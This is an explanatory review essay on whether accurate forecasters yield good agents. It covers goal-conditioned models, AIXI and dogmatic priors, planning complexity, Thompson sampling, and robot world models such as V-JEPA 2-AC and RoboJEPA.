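Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, explain that the agent fails because the conditioned forecaster identifies first moves that tend to lead to a win if the players in its data choose the later moves. The agent needs the first move that is best if it chooses the later moves itself. The AIXI formula gives that move because it takes the maximum over the later actions as well as the first.

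The failure gets worse as winning requires more good moves. If winning with diamonds took ten in a row, a random player who opened with a diamond would win only 1 time in 512. The conditioned agent would open with a diamond in only 1 game in 257, even though it would win every game it opened that way.

### Luck mistaken for skill

Conditioning a forecaster on a good outcome also conditions it on good luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with two gambles and a safe action that always gives a reward of 1. One of the gambles gives 1 half the time and otherwise loses an average of 6, so its average reward is −2.5. The data contain each action equally often. A third of the episodes with a reward of exactly 1 came from this gamble, so an agent conditioned on a reward of 1 chooses it a third of the time. The agent's average reward is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3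 × 1 = −0.17, no matter how much data the forecaster has.

Asking for a higher return can lead an agent to choose worse actions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), conditioning on a high return favours actions that might turn out unusually well over actions with a good average return. If the other gamble were the only action that ever returned 5, an agent that asked for 5 would choose it every time.

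In a deterministic environment, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again, so luck doesn't matter. Paster and colleagues proved that in a random environment, an agent can reliably achieve a goal by conditioning on it only if the goal carries no information about luck. This means that, given the agent's actions, learning that it achieved the goal must not change the probabilities of the environment's responses.

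They used this result to design a fix. A network sorts the recorded episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond. Each episode then gets its group's average reward as a label instead of its own reward. In the gambling example, the groups could be the three actions, so every episode with the first gamble would have the label −2.5, whether it won or lost.

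Paster and colleagues compared the two ways of labelling on the gambling problem, on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and on the puzzle game 2048. They also tested a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action. The highest possible average score is 1 in every task.

| Task | Conditioned on the episode's own reward | Conditioned on the group's average | Value-based method |
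| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Ordinary conditioning still beat the value-based method at Connect Four, so luck hurts conditioning much more on some tasks than on others. Earlier tests of Decision Transformers mostly used simulated robots and Atari games, which involve almost no chance.

### Retraining on the agent's own actions

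Delusion and incoherence have a common repair, which is to let the agent act, record what happens, and train the forecaster on the record. The stock trader's new record contains purchases followed by losses, from which the forecaster learns that a purchase makes a profit only half the time. In the card game, the agent now wins every game it opens with a diamond and half of those it opens with a heart. Each time the forecaster retrains on the agent's winning games, the odds of opening with a diamond therefore double:

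| Rounds of retraining | Games opened with a diamond | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 83% |
| 3 | 4/5 | 90% |
| 4 | 8/9 | 94% |

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* proves that this process converges on an optimal policy. The proof covers problems with a fixed number of steps, finitely many states and actions, and a result that is either success or failure. It also requires that the original players had some chance of taking every action in every situation. If none of them had ever opened with a diamond, the conditioned forecaster would never do so either, even after retraining.

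Karwowski and Douglas later proved that no round of retraining lowers the agent's expected return. They also showed that, where actions have predictable effects, retraining is equivalent to giving the original forecaster a stricter condition. Suppose the condition is that a random player's cards won twice in a row. Playing three diamonds has a probability of 1/8 and always wins twice. Opening with a heart has a probability of 1/2 and wins twice a quarter of the time, which also gives 1/8. Half of the players who won twice therefore opened with a diamond, the same share as after one round of retraining. To get better decisions, an engineer can thus spend extra computation once, on retraining, or each time the agent acts, for example by generating several candidates and keeping the best.

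Retraining corrects mistakes about luck only if success is defined well. If success means a reward of exactly 1, retraining reduces the share of bad gambles from 1/3 to 1/5 and then to 1/9. If success means a reward of 5 and only a gamble can yield that much, every successful episode contains the gamble, and retraining on those episodes changes nothing. The convergence theorem guarantees the highest chance of success, which may not give the highest average reward.

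The same paper reports two small experiments. In the first, a transformer learned to open a 15-switch padlock from games played by experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed. Since the experts never failed, the model learned to predict that the lock would open once a player had finished with the last few switches. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between this prediction and the true probability fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the model trained on its own attempts.

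The model's accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the model could not learn from retraining what the experts had known. A model trained on random play instead of the experts' games reached only 0.05%. Nearly all of the skill therefore came from the forecaster's training, and acting mainly corrected the model's predictions about when it would succeed.

In the second experiment, a transformer was trained on every possible game of tic-tac-toe and then played against an opponent that moved at random. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. When the model moved first, it averaged 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on winning. Two rounds of training on its own games raised the conditioned score to 0.83. The measured incoherence fell and then rose, which doesn't contradict the theory, since the proof shows only that incoherence vanishes in the limit. Karwowski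 and Douglas found a clearer pattern in 140 small, randomly generated problems, where incoherence almost always fell as return rose over four rounds of retraining.

### Evidence from language models

Developers train AI assistants on their own outputs, mainly through reinforcement learning, so the repair is already standard practice. If delusion and incoherence matter in language models, they should be most visible in models with little such training.

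Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on a task much like the slot machine. Each model saw a history of button presses and rewards in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, copied the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low, while the largest, with 27 billion, did so 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own attempts reduced its copying from 70% to 35% in histories with up to ten repetitions, but copying remained common in histories with many more.

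The small model may have been continuing a pattern, although its behaviour looks like the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues simulated. Self-delusion should be just as strong in a larger model trained on the same kind of data, but here increasing the model's size removed most of the copying.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of the models' earlier replies. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. A good forecaster would behave this way, because a transcript full of mistakes probably has a careless author who will make more. When a model acts on that prediction, it gets sums wrong that it could have done correctly.

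Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have optimized the models for correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that the models may not have used the record, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the record also helped models that don't reason first, so the result isn't clear evidence that retraining fixed the problem.

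Reasoning models still rely on their own written reasoning within a single decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a small grid to collect a key and reach a goal. When they replaced the start of its reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the model chose its move based on the transplanted text.

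A model's reliance on its own output as evidence isn't always a mistake. The argument about delusions assumes an ideal forecaster, which has already drawn every conclusion it can from its observations and so learns nothing from its own output. A real model may need many steps to work something out, and its notes then contain results it didn't have before. It should rely on those results but not on its guesses, and both appear as ordinary text.

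A model must recognize its own words before it can treat them differently from other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants can do this to some extent. They had five models answer the same questions, then measured how uncertain each was about the next word as it read the answers. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. A version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text showed no such difference. In checkpoints from another model, the effect appeared after the first stage of assistant training, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning later strengthened it.

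Asvin G. and Lindsey tested older models on simple questions. They did not test them as agents, whose own words are mixed with web pages, files and the output of other programs. A model that recognizes its own text might still not treat that text as an intervention. The assistants became more confident after reading their own words, but we would also expect this from a model that takes its own guesses as evidence.

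## Choosing well with a perfect forecaster

According to premise 3, once an agent can predict the consequences of its actions, it can choose one with a generic search that takes little compute. To test this, suppose an agent has a flawless world model that predicts the result of any action in a single step.

The agent wants to open a lock built on a one-way function, which turns a key of n bits into an output that looks random. The lock opens for one particular output. The agent can predict the output of any given key in one step, but finding a key that produces the right output may take about 2ⁿ steps, because there may be no better method than trying one key after another. At a billion keys a second, trying every 64-bit key would take about 585 years.

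A perfect model makes some hard problems easy. In the corridor with 20 doors, an agent that picked handles at random got through about once in a million attempts. An agent with a perfect model can check both handles at the first door, then both at the second, and so on, which takes at most 40 predictions. The lock is harder because the agent can't tell when it is close. A key with 63 correct bits produces an output that looks as wrong as any other incorrect key's.

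Cryptographers usually can't prove that a function has no shortcut. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) proves that some planning problems have no shortcut for planners that can only run a simulator and observe its output. In the paper's example, the agent makes H choices in a row between two options, and only one of the 2ᴴ possible sequences ends in a reward. A planner that reliably does well on such problems has to call the simulator on the order of 2ᴴ times.

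### Counting plans

With 10 actions available at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years.

Planners can often avoid this because different plans lead to the same situations. Suppose a reservoir has 1,000 possible levels and the operator can see the current one. The best action depends only on the level and the number of days left. A planner can start with the last day, record the best action for each level, and work backwards. For each of 20 days, 1,000 levels and 10 actions, it averages over 1,000 possible levels for the next day. That takes 2 × 10⁸ small calculations, which a computer can do in about a second. This method, called dynamic programming, becomes impractical when there are too many states, as with a river that has 20 reservoirs, each at one of 10 levels, and therefore 10²⁰ states.

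Kearns and colleagues introduced a sparse sampling algorithm whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states. From the current state, the algorithm simulates each of k actions C times. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of H steps. Then it works back to the current state, averaging over the C samples for each action and taking the highest average at each state. Choosing an action only requires a good estimate of each action's average value, which a few samples can provide even though they give a poor picture of where the action might lead.

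The method needs about (kC)ᴴ simulator calls, which grows exponentially with the horizon H, and its guarantee requires a very large C. Suppose there are two actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step counts half as much as the one before. The formula then gives more than 10⁵⁰ simulator calls to guarantee coming within a tenth of the largest possible total. Practical planners use far fewer samples and give up the guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses this trade-off to explain why tree search works in problems with huge numbers of states, provided the planner doesn't have to look far ahead.

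The example with a single rewarded sequence shows that no planner can avoid exponential computation in general, but many problems have structure that makes planning easier. In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) let all candidate actions share one set of sampled next states. For each action, their planner weights every sampled state by how likely that action is to lead there. With 1,000 sampled states per step, 10 actions and 20 steps, this again takes about 2 × 10⁸ small calculations, while a tree with only 10 samples per action would have 10⁴⁰ branches. They proved that the computation can grow polynomially with the horizon if, among other conditions, different actions lead to overlapping sets of states. The single-reward example lacks this overlap because each choice leads to a state that no other choice can reach.

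### When the state is hidden

Planning is much harder if the agent can't see the state, even if it knows every probability exactly. With 10 actions and 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10⁴⁰ possible histories, and the best action may depend on the whole history. As *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) notes, even writing down the optimal policy can take exponential space. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem with a hidden state.)

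The belief state summarizes the history without losing anything relevant, but there are too many possible beliefs. For a system with 20 states, there are about 20 million beliefs if the planner rounds each probability to the nearest 10%, and about 5 × 10²¹ if it rounds to the nearest 1%. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) reviews proofs that planning is hard for any method, not just the known ones. Exact planning is PSPACE-hard even if the sensor has no random noise, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Approximate planning is hard too.

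Dobson and colleagues also found that approximate planning takes much less computation if some rule can guess the state from a single observation and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. If ρ is 0.5, the probability that at least one of the last seven guesses is right is more than 99%. If ρ is 0.1, reaching the same probability takes 44 guesses. If the planner could identify a right guess, it could discard everything before it. Since it can't, it keeps a probability for each possible time of the latest right guess, which is still a far shorter summary than the full history.

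Planning then takes a quasipolynomial amount of computation, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no planner can do better in general. A better sensor can therefore reduce the computation needed to choose actions, even if the forecaster's probabilities were already exact with the old sensor.

### Learned shortcuts

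A planner can also save work by learning which possibilities to ignore. A learned policy narrows the search to a few promising actions at each step. A learned value estimate predicts how well things will go from a given state, so the search can stop before the last step. The table shows how many plans remain in the example with 10 actions and 20 steps.

| How far the search goes | All 10 actions at each step | 3 promising actions at each step |
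| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 steps | 10²⁰ | 3.5 billion |
| 5 steps, then a value estimate | 100,000 | 243 |

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is an old but clear example. It was given the rules, so it could predict the board exactly after any sequence of moves. A single neural network both suggested promising moves and estimated the value of positions. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports an Elo rating of 3,055 for the network when it chose moves without any search, and 5,185 for the program when it used the network to guide a search. According to the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

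The network was itself trained using search. AlphaGo Zero searched for a better move than the network's first choice, trained the network to prefer that move, and repeated this over 29 million games against itself. Much of the computation needed to choose a move was therefore done in training instead of during the game.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested where search matters most in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that has to learn its model. Across eight tasks, search helped most during training, by generating experience and providing better actions for the network to learn from. Searching only two steps ahead was surprisingly effective, even in 9×9 Go. Search did little to help agents in mazes very different from those they had trained on.

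Learned shortcuts make premise 3 more plausible but premise 4 less so, because they are learned for a particular goal. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo Zero could still predict the board perfectly. But its policy and value estimates would guide the search towards losing moves, and it would have to relearn both.

### Prediction without limits on computation

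Suppose now that computation is free. The agent can then open the lock at once, because it can try every key in its model before it acts. To see whether a good predictor is enough for a good agent under these conditions, one can start with Solomonoff's predictor, the ideal described earlier. It assigns a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

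Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. To predict the next symbol, we compare the probabilities of the possible continuations.

Suppose a program of K bits generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones. That program is one term of the sum, so ξ always gives the sequence so far a probability of at least 2^(−K). Each time ξ makes a mistake, by giving the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole sequence at least halves, so this can happen at most K times. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, ξ makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence.

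Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a similar bound for random sequences. If μ is the true distribution and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes it, then

Σ over t of E[ (ξ(next bit | past) − μ(next bit | past))² ] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ)

apart from a constant. Since the total error is finite even over an infinite future, the individual errors must shrink towards zero. The choice of programming language makes little difference. If translating from one language to another takes 500 bits, the limit on mistakes rises by at most 500.

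Although no computer can calculate ξ exactly, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes Solomonoff's method as a universal solution to all passive prediction problems, in which the predictor's output does not affect what it predicts.

### From the predictor to AIXI

AIXI uses this predictor to search over plans, as described earlier. With the predictor written out in full, the agent's choice at step k is the action aₖ that achieves

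max over aₖ, Σ over oₖ, …, max over aₘ, Σ over oₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum is the predictor. It covers every program q that outputs exactly the observations and rewards under consideration when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. These observations and rewards include the ones already received, so a program that got any of those wrong has no weight. Because each later choice can depend on what the agent has seen by then, AIXI explores exactly as much as is worthwhile under its prior.

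The goal appears only in the bracketed term, which sums the remaining rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI by replacing this sum with any continuous utility function. Premise 4 is therefore true in this ideal case.

It matters that the programs take actions as inputs. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a variant of AIXI whose predictor tries to predict actions and observations as one sequence, much as a forecaster trained on records of behaviour does. In a trivial environment where each observation repeats the agent's latest action, this predictor never becomes permanently sure of the next observation for some infinite sequences of actions, while AIXI's own predictor learns the rule.

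No program can generate those action sequences, and the variant agent might never choose them, so whether the agent would fail in practice is still unknown. The probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 partly fixes the problem, because the variant predictor can then learn any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter expect that rescaling won't work for random environments, but they haven't proved it.

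According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more expected reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by the prior. This doesn't mean that AIXI does well in any particular environment. Hutter gives two examples in which no agent could have a guarantee like the predictor's.

In the first, the agent's first action leads either to a reward of 1 at every later step or to no reward ever again, and the agent can't know in advance which action is the good one. A wrong first guess is a single mistake for a predictor, but it leaves the agent with no reward at any later step.

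In the second example, only one of about a million actions earns a reward, and a program needs about 20 bits to specify it. A predictor sees the correct answer after each guess, so it learns quickly. The agent learns only that its last try was wrong, so in the worst case it needs about a million tries. In general, a program length of K bits limits a predictor to about K mistakes, but an agent may make about 2ᴷ. This is like the lock example, except that the agent can't find the answer by trying every action inside the model, because it doesn't know what the right output is.

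### Forecasts for actions never taken

Hutter nevertheless expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other agent would learn significantly faster. But his convergence proof doesn't cover forecasts for actions the agent never takes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how serious this gap is. Suppose AIXI controls a dam, with future reward measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the gate half open earns 0.2, and opening it fully would earn 1. Suppose also that AIXI's prior includes a punishing hypothesis, under which the dam behaves normally as long as the gate stays half open, but any other setting ends all reward forever. This hypothesis has ten times the weight of all the ordinary hypotheses combined.

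As long as the gate stays half open, the punishing hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones combined, so no observation can lower its probability from 10/11, or 91%. Opening the gate fully has an expected value of at most 9% × 1 = 0.09, which is less than 0.2. AIXI therefore leaves the gate half open forever, even though its forecasts of what it will see may be perfect.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They proved that for any computable policy and any positive threshold, however small, there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as its expected reward stays above the threshold. The prior still gives every computable environment some weight, and would do almost no harm to a pure predictor. The ordinary hypotheses keep 1/11 of the weight, so by the halving argument, the limit on mistakes rises by log₂ 11, or about 3.5. The same change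 can make an agent lose most of the reward it could have earned.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI bad at prediction even when prediction is its task. If AIXI earns a reward for each bit it guesses correctly, and the prior favours a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI does worse than random guessing. The problem disappears if AIXI maximises only the next reward, because the threat of losing later rewards then has no effect.

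Leike and Hutter agree that such a prior is unnatural, but they point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the chosen programming language to be easy to translate to and from a reference language still leaves the reference language to be chosen. They also cite earlier work by Laurent Orseau showing that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments, so the problem is not limited to priors designed to make AIXI fail. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the construction to other classes of environments, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as the notable example of how AIXI can fail.

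Other proofs of AIXI's optimality offer little reassurance. Hutter showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones, because for any policy and any given rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

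The underlying cause is a lack of exploration. A passive predictor receives the next observation whatever it predicts, and that observation corrects it. An agent can correct its forecasts about an action only by taking that action or a related one, and whether it does so depends on those same forecasts. If the agent is too optimistic about an action, it tries the action and discovers the error, but if it is too pessimistic, it may never try it, and the error can persist indefinitely.

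### Acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis

Thompson sampling is a way to keep exploring. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, updates the probabilities, and draws again. This is much the same way the imitation model found the best slot-machine arm once it treated its own pulls as interventions.

At the dam, each draw has a 9% chance of picking an ordinary hypothesis instead of the punishing one. If the ordinary hypotheses favour a fully open gate, the agent will open it fully after 11 draws on average. If the rewards then continue, that single observation refutes the punishing hypothesis.

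Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that Thompson sampling works for any countable class of environments that includes the true one, such as all computable environments. The agent follows each sampled hypothesis long enough to cover nearly all of the future reward that matters to it. The expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value then shrinks to zero, as long as the prior gives every environment in the class positive weight. The theorem doesn't include a rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate is probably impossible for such large classes.

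The theorem also compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current situation. Suppose opening the gate really does destroy the dam. Thompson sampling will eventually open it. No policy can earn anything after that, so the agent counts as optimal, even though AIXI with the dogmatic prior would have kept earning 0.2.

Leike and colleagues therefore had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes in order to show that its total loss grows more slowly than time. Hutter's example, in which the first action decides everything, shows why an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. An agent that never takes an action it considers potentially disastrous may never learn that the action is safe. Better prediction can't remove this dilemma, because the two hypotheses about the dam make the same predictions about everything the agent has seen.

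## Evidence from learned world models

AIXI can keep a false forecast about the gate forever because it never takes the action that would correct the forecast. Learned world models have a milder form of this problem, since a planner may use them to evaluate actions absent from their training data.

Engineers turn a forecaster into an agent in two main ways. Some train the predictor first, freeze it, and add a planner. Others train the predictor and the policy together, so that the policy's experience keeps correcting the predictor and rewards can influence what it learns. If prediction and control are separable in learning, an agent built on a frozen predictor should do about as well as one whose predictor and policy were trained together.

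### Sixty-two hours of robot data

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video that came without a record of anyone's actions. The encoder is a network that turns video into a grid of numbers called a representation. During training, they hid patches of each clip, and a second network predicted the representation of the hidden patches from the visible ones. Because the target is a representation rather than pixels, the model can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each blade of grass.

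Like the forecaster trained on reservoir levels, this model has no input for an action. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter network to predict the next frame's representation from the earlier frames, the position of a robot's hand, and an action. They trained it on less than 62 hours of short clips from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The clips came without rewards or task labels, and some showed failed attempts. The resulting world model is called V-JEPA 2-AC.

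The goal is a photograph of how the scene should look at the end. The robot then chooses each action as follows:

1. The planner draws 800 candidate actions at random.
2. The world model predicts the representation of the next frame for each candidate.
3. The planner measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the goal photograph, and keeps the closest few.
4. It draws new candidates from the region around those few, and repeats the process for ten rounds.
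5. The robot carries out the average of the best candidates, takes a new picture, and starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two labs that don't appear in Droid, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded actions. Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings and then from all of Droid, far more action data than the 23,000 recordings V-JEPA 2-AC used. In one lab they also ran the same planner on Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video and then on Droid.

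| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, same lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | – | 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | – | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
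| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

A model that generates every frame, as Cosmos does, may forecast well but still be too slow to plan with. On the same graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action and Cosmos took 4 minutes, even though Cosmos compared only a tenth as many candidates. Each prediction took V-JEPA 2-AC about 2 milliseconds and Cosmos about 300.

The world model didn't have to be very accurate. In one reaching task, the move it rated best went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have. Such an error does little harm when the robot looks again after every move.

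But the planner searched only one action ahead. That is enough for reaching, where every good move makes the scene look more like the goal. To pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, the robot must first go to the cup, which may not make the scene look more like the final photograph. Assran and colleagues therefore did the long-range planning themselves, supplying two more photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The robot worked towards the first photograph for 4 actions, the second for 10 and the final one for 4. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, since the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move.

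### A hundred times more action data

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gave the robot only the final photograph. It kept the same basic design but trained on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, about 108 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. Its action-conditioned predictors ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The choice of frozen encoder still mattered. Predictors built on the original encoder had not improved reliably with size, so all of RoboJEPA's predictors used a newer one, V-JEPA 2.1.

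In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a consistent order as training computation grew. The robot could move its hand to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and could do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. Getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²², and pushing an object towards a target took at least about 10²².

Zholus and colleagues found that RoboJEPA models with lower prediction error also controlled the robot better. Lambert and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's likelihood and the reward obtained by using it. The results may differ because the RoboJEPA models vary widely in accuracy, with the largest more than 360 times the size of the smallest, and because Zholus and colleagues measured error over nine chained predictions, using the same distance that the planner minimises.

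Even so, the link was weak at first in the obstacle task, where a model with 300 million parameters performed better than one with a billion. Those models had learned to chain only two predictions. When Zholus and colleagues had them chain ten in the last phase of training and also used sharper images, performance rose steadily with computation. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

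They then tried the models on a real arm, alongside two policies that map camera images and a written instruction directly to movements:

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π₀-FAST (policy) | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ (policy) | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |

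Zholus and colleagues present the policies' scores as context because the goals and training differed, but the pattern is still informative. The policies did best at the hardest task, probably because Droid consists mostly of picking and placing and contains few instructions to lift something. RoboJEPA's success fell as the tasks got harder, as one would expect from a planner that doesn't depend on how often people performed each task.

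RoboJEPA's 27% success rate at picking and placing is well below the 65% to 80% that V-JEPA 2-AC reached with a smaller model and far less action data. The experiments used different objects and cameras, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the two extra photographs probably account for much of the difference. More of the same data may not close the gap, since the fitted curves suggest that RoboJEPA has little left to learn from its current recordings. Zholus and colleagues expect that further progress will require more varied recordings of actions, not just larger models.

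### What the representation leaves out

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner et al., 2026) reports a case where the representation itself causes planning to fail. The paper tests LeWM, a small world model that learns its encoder and predictor together from recordings of the task. LeWM succeeds in 98% of trials at PushT, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a large T-shaped block. In similar scenes that the researchers built with several small objects, it succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials. A hand-written controller that could read the true positions succeeded in 82%.

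Random actions change 0.64% of the picture per step in PushT, but only 0.37% in the new scenes. When so little of the picture changes with the agent's actions, an encoder can leave out the disc and the objects with little increase in its prediction error. Strohm and colleagues could not recover the position of either from LeWM's representation, which was almost the same whatever the agent did. The planner therefore rated all plans about equally.

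To fix this, the researchers added a small network during training that predicts which action came between two successive representations. This forces the encoder to keep information about whatever the action changed. Overall success rose from 0.3% to 35%. It reached 99% on trials that required only moving the disc and 16% on a hard pushing task, but stayed at zero on the hardest pushing task. When the researchers shuffled the action labels, the improvement disappeared.

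They also compared frozen and trained encoders, using the same data and planner. With DINOv2, a frozen general-purpose image encoder, the agent succeeded in 5% of trials without the extra network and 16% with it. With an encoder trained on the task's recordings and the extra network, it succeeded in 37%, more than double the frozen encoder's best rate. But the extra training signal contained only actions, with no goal or reward, so the encoder had to learn what the agent could affect but not the agent's goal.

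Recordings can also leave out the results a planner most needs to avoid. Demonstrations mostly succeed, so a model may learn that an object rises whenever the gripper closes and lifts, much as the stock-trading forecaster learned that every purchase makes a profit. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe world models that predict a successful lift after a missed grasp. To reduce this error, they used about 6,500 hours of training data, including 71 hours of simulated robot data with many failures.

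They then ran 12 combinations of robot policy and task inside the model and compared the success rates with those of real robots. According to the fitted lines, a policy that always fails in reality would seem to succeed 18% of the time in a model trained without the failures, and 11% of the time in one trained with them. Premise 1, that accurate forecasts of observed data carry over to one's own actions, is therefore only partly true of these models.

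### Training the model and the policy together

The modern joint designs developed from a modular one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built an agent in 2018 from a separate image encoder, forecaster and controller, and trained the controller inside the forecaster's simulations.

DeepMind's MuZero couples prediction and control tightly by training three networks together on games that the agent plays. One network turns the observation into an internal state, another predicts how an action changes that state and what reward follows, and the third suggests moves and estimates the state's value. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and Go without knowing the rules in advance. Because it learns by playing, every observation comes with an action, but such data is much easier to collect in a board game than on a robot. Its model is also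 specialised to one goal, as value-equivalent models generally are.

The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and others, keep prediction and control more separate. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their three parts: a world model that generates imagined runs, a critic that estimates the value of states, and an actor that chooses actions. The agent repeatedly acts, stores what happened, trains the world model on that experience, and trains the actor and critic on imagined runs. If the actor has learned to exploit a mistake in the world model, the next real run is likely to reveal it, and the model learns from that run.

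*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Every trained agent found diamonds within 100 million steps. At the game's 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of continuous play, whereas experienced human players take about 20 minutes.

The same paper tested which training signals made the world model useful. In some runs, the researchers stopped the reward and value predictions from shaping the model's representation, and in others they did the same to image reconstruction. DreamerV3 depended mainly on reconstruction, which uses no information about the task. So even when everything trains together, most of the useful learning can come from prediction that doesn't depend on the task.

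Dreamer 4, the latest in the line, is closer to the frozen design than its predecessors. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its three phases of training. The network first learned to predict Minecraft video, using recorded actions for only a small part of the footage. It then learned to predict players' actions and rewards for a given task. Finally, the researchers froze the network and trained two small added parts, a policy and a value estimate, on its imagined runs.

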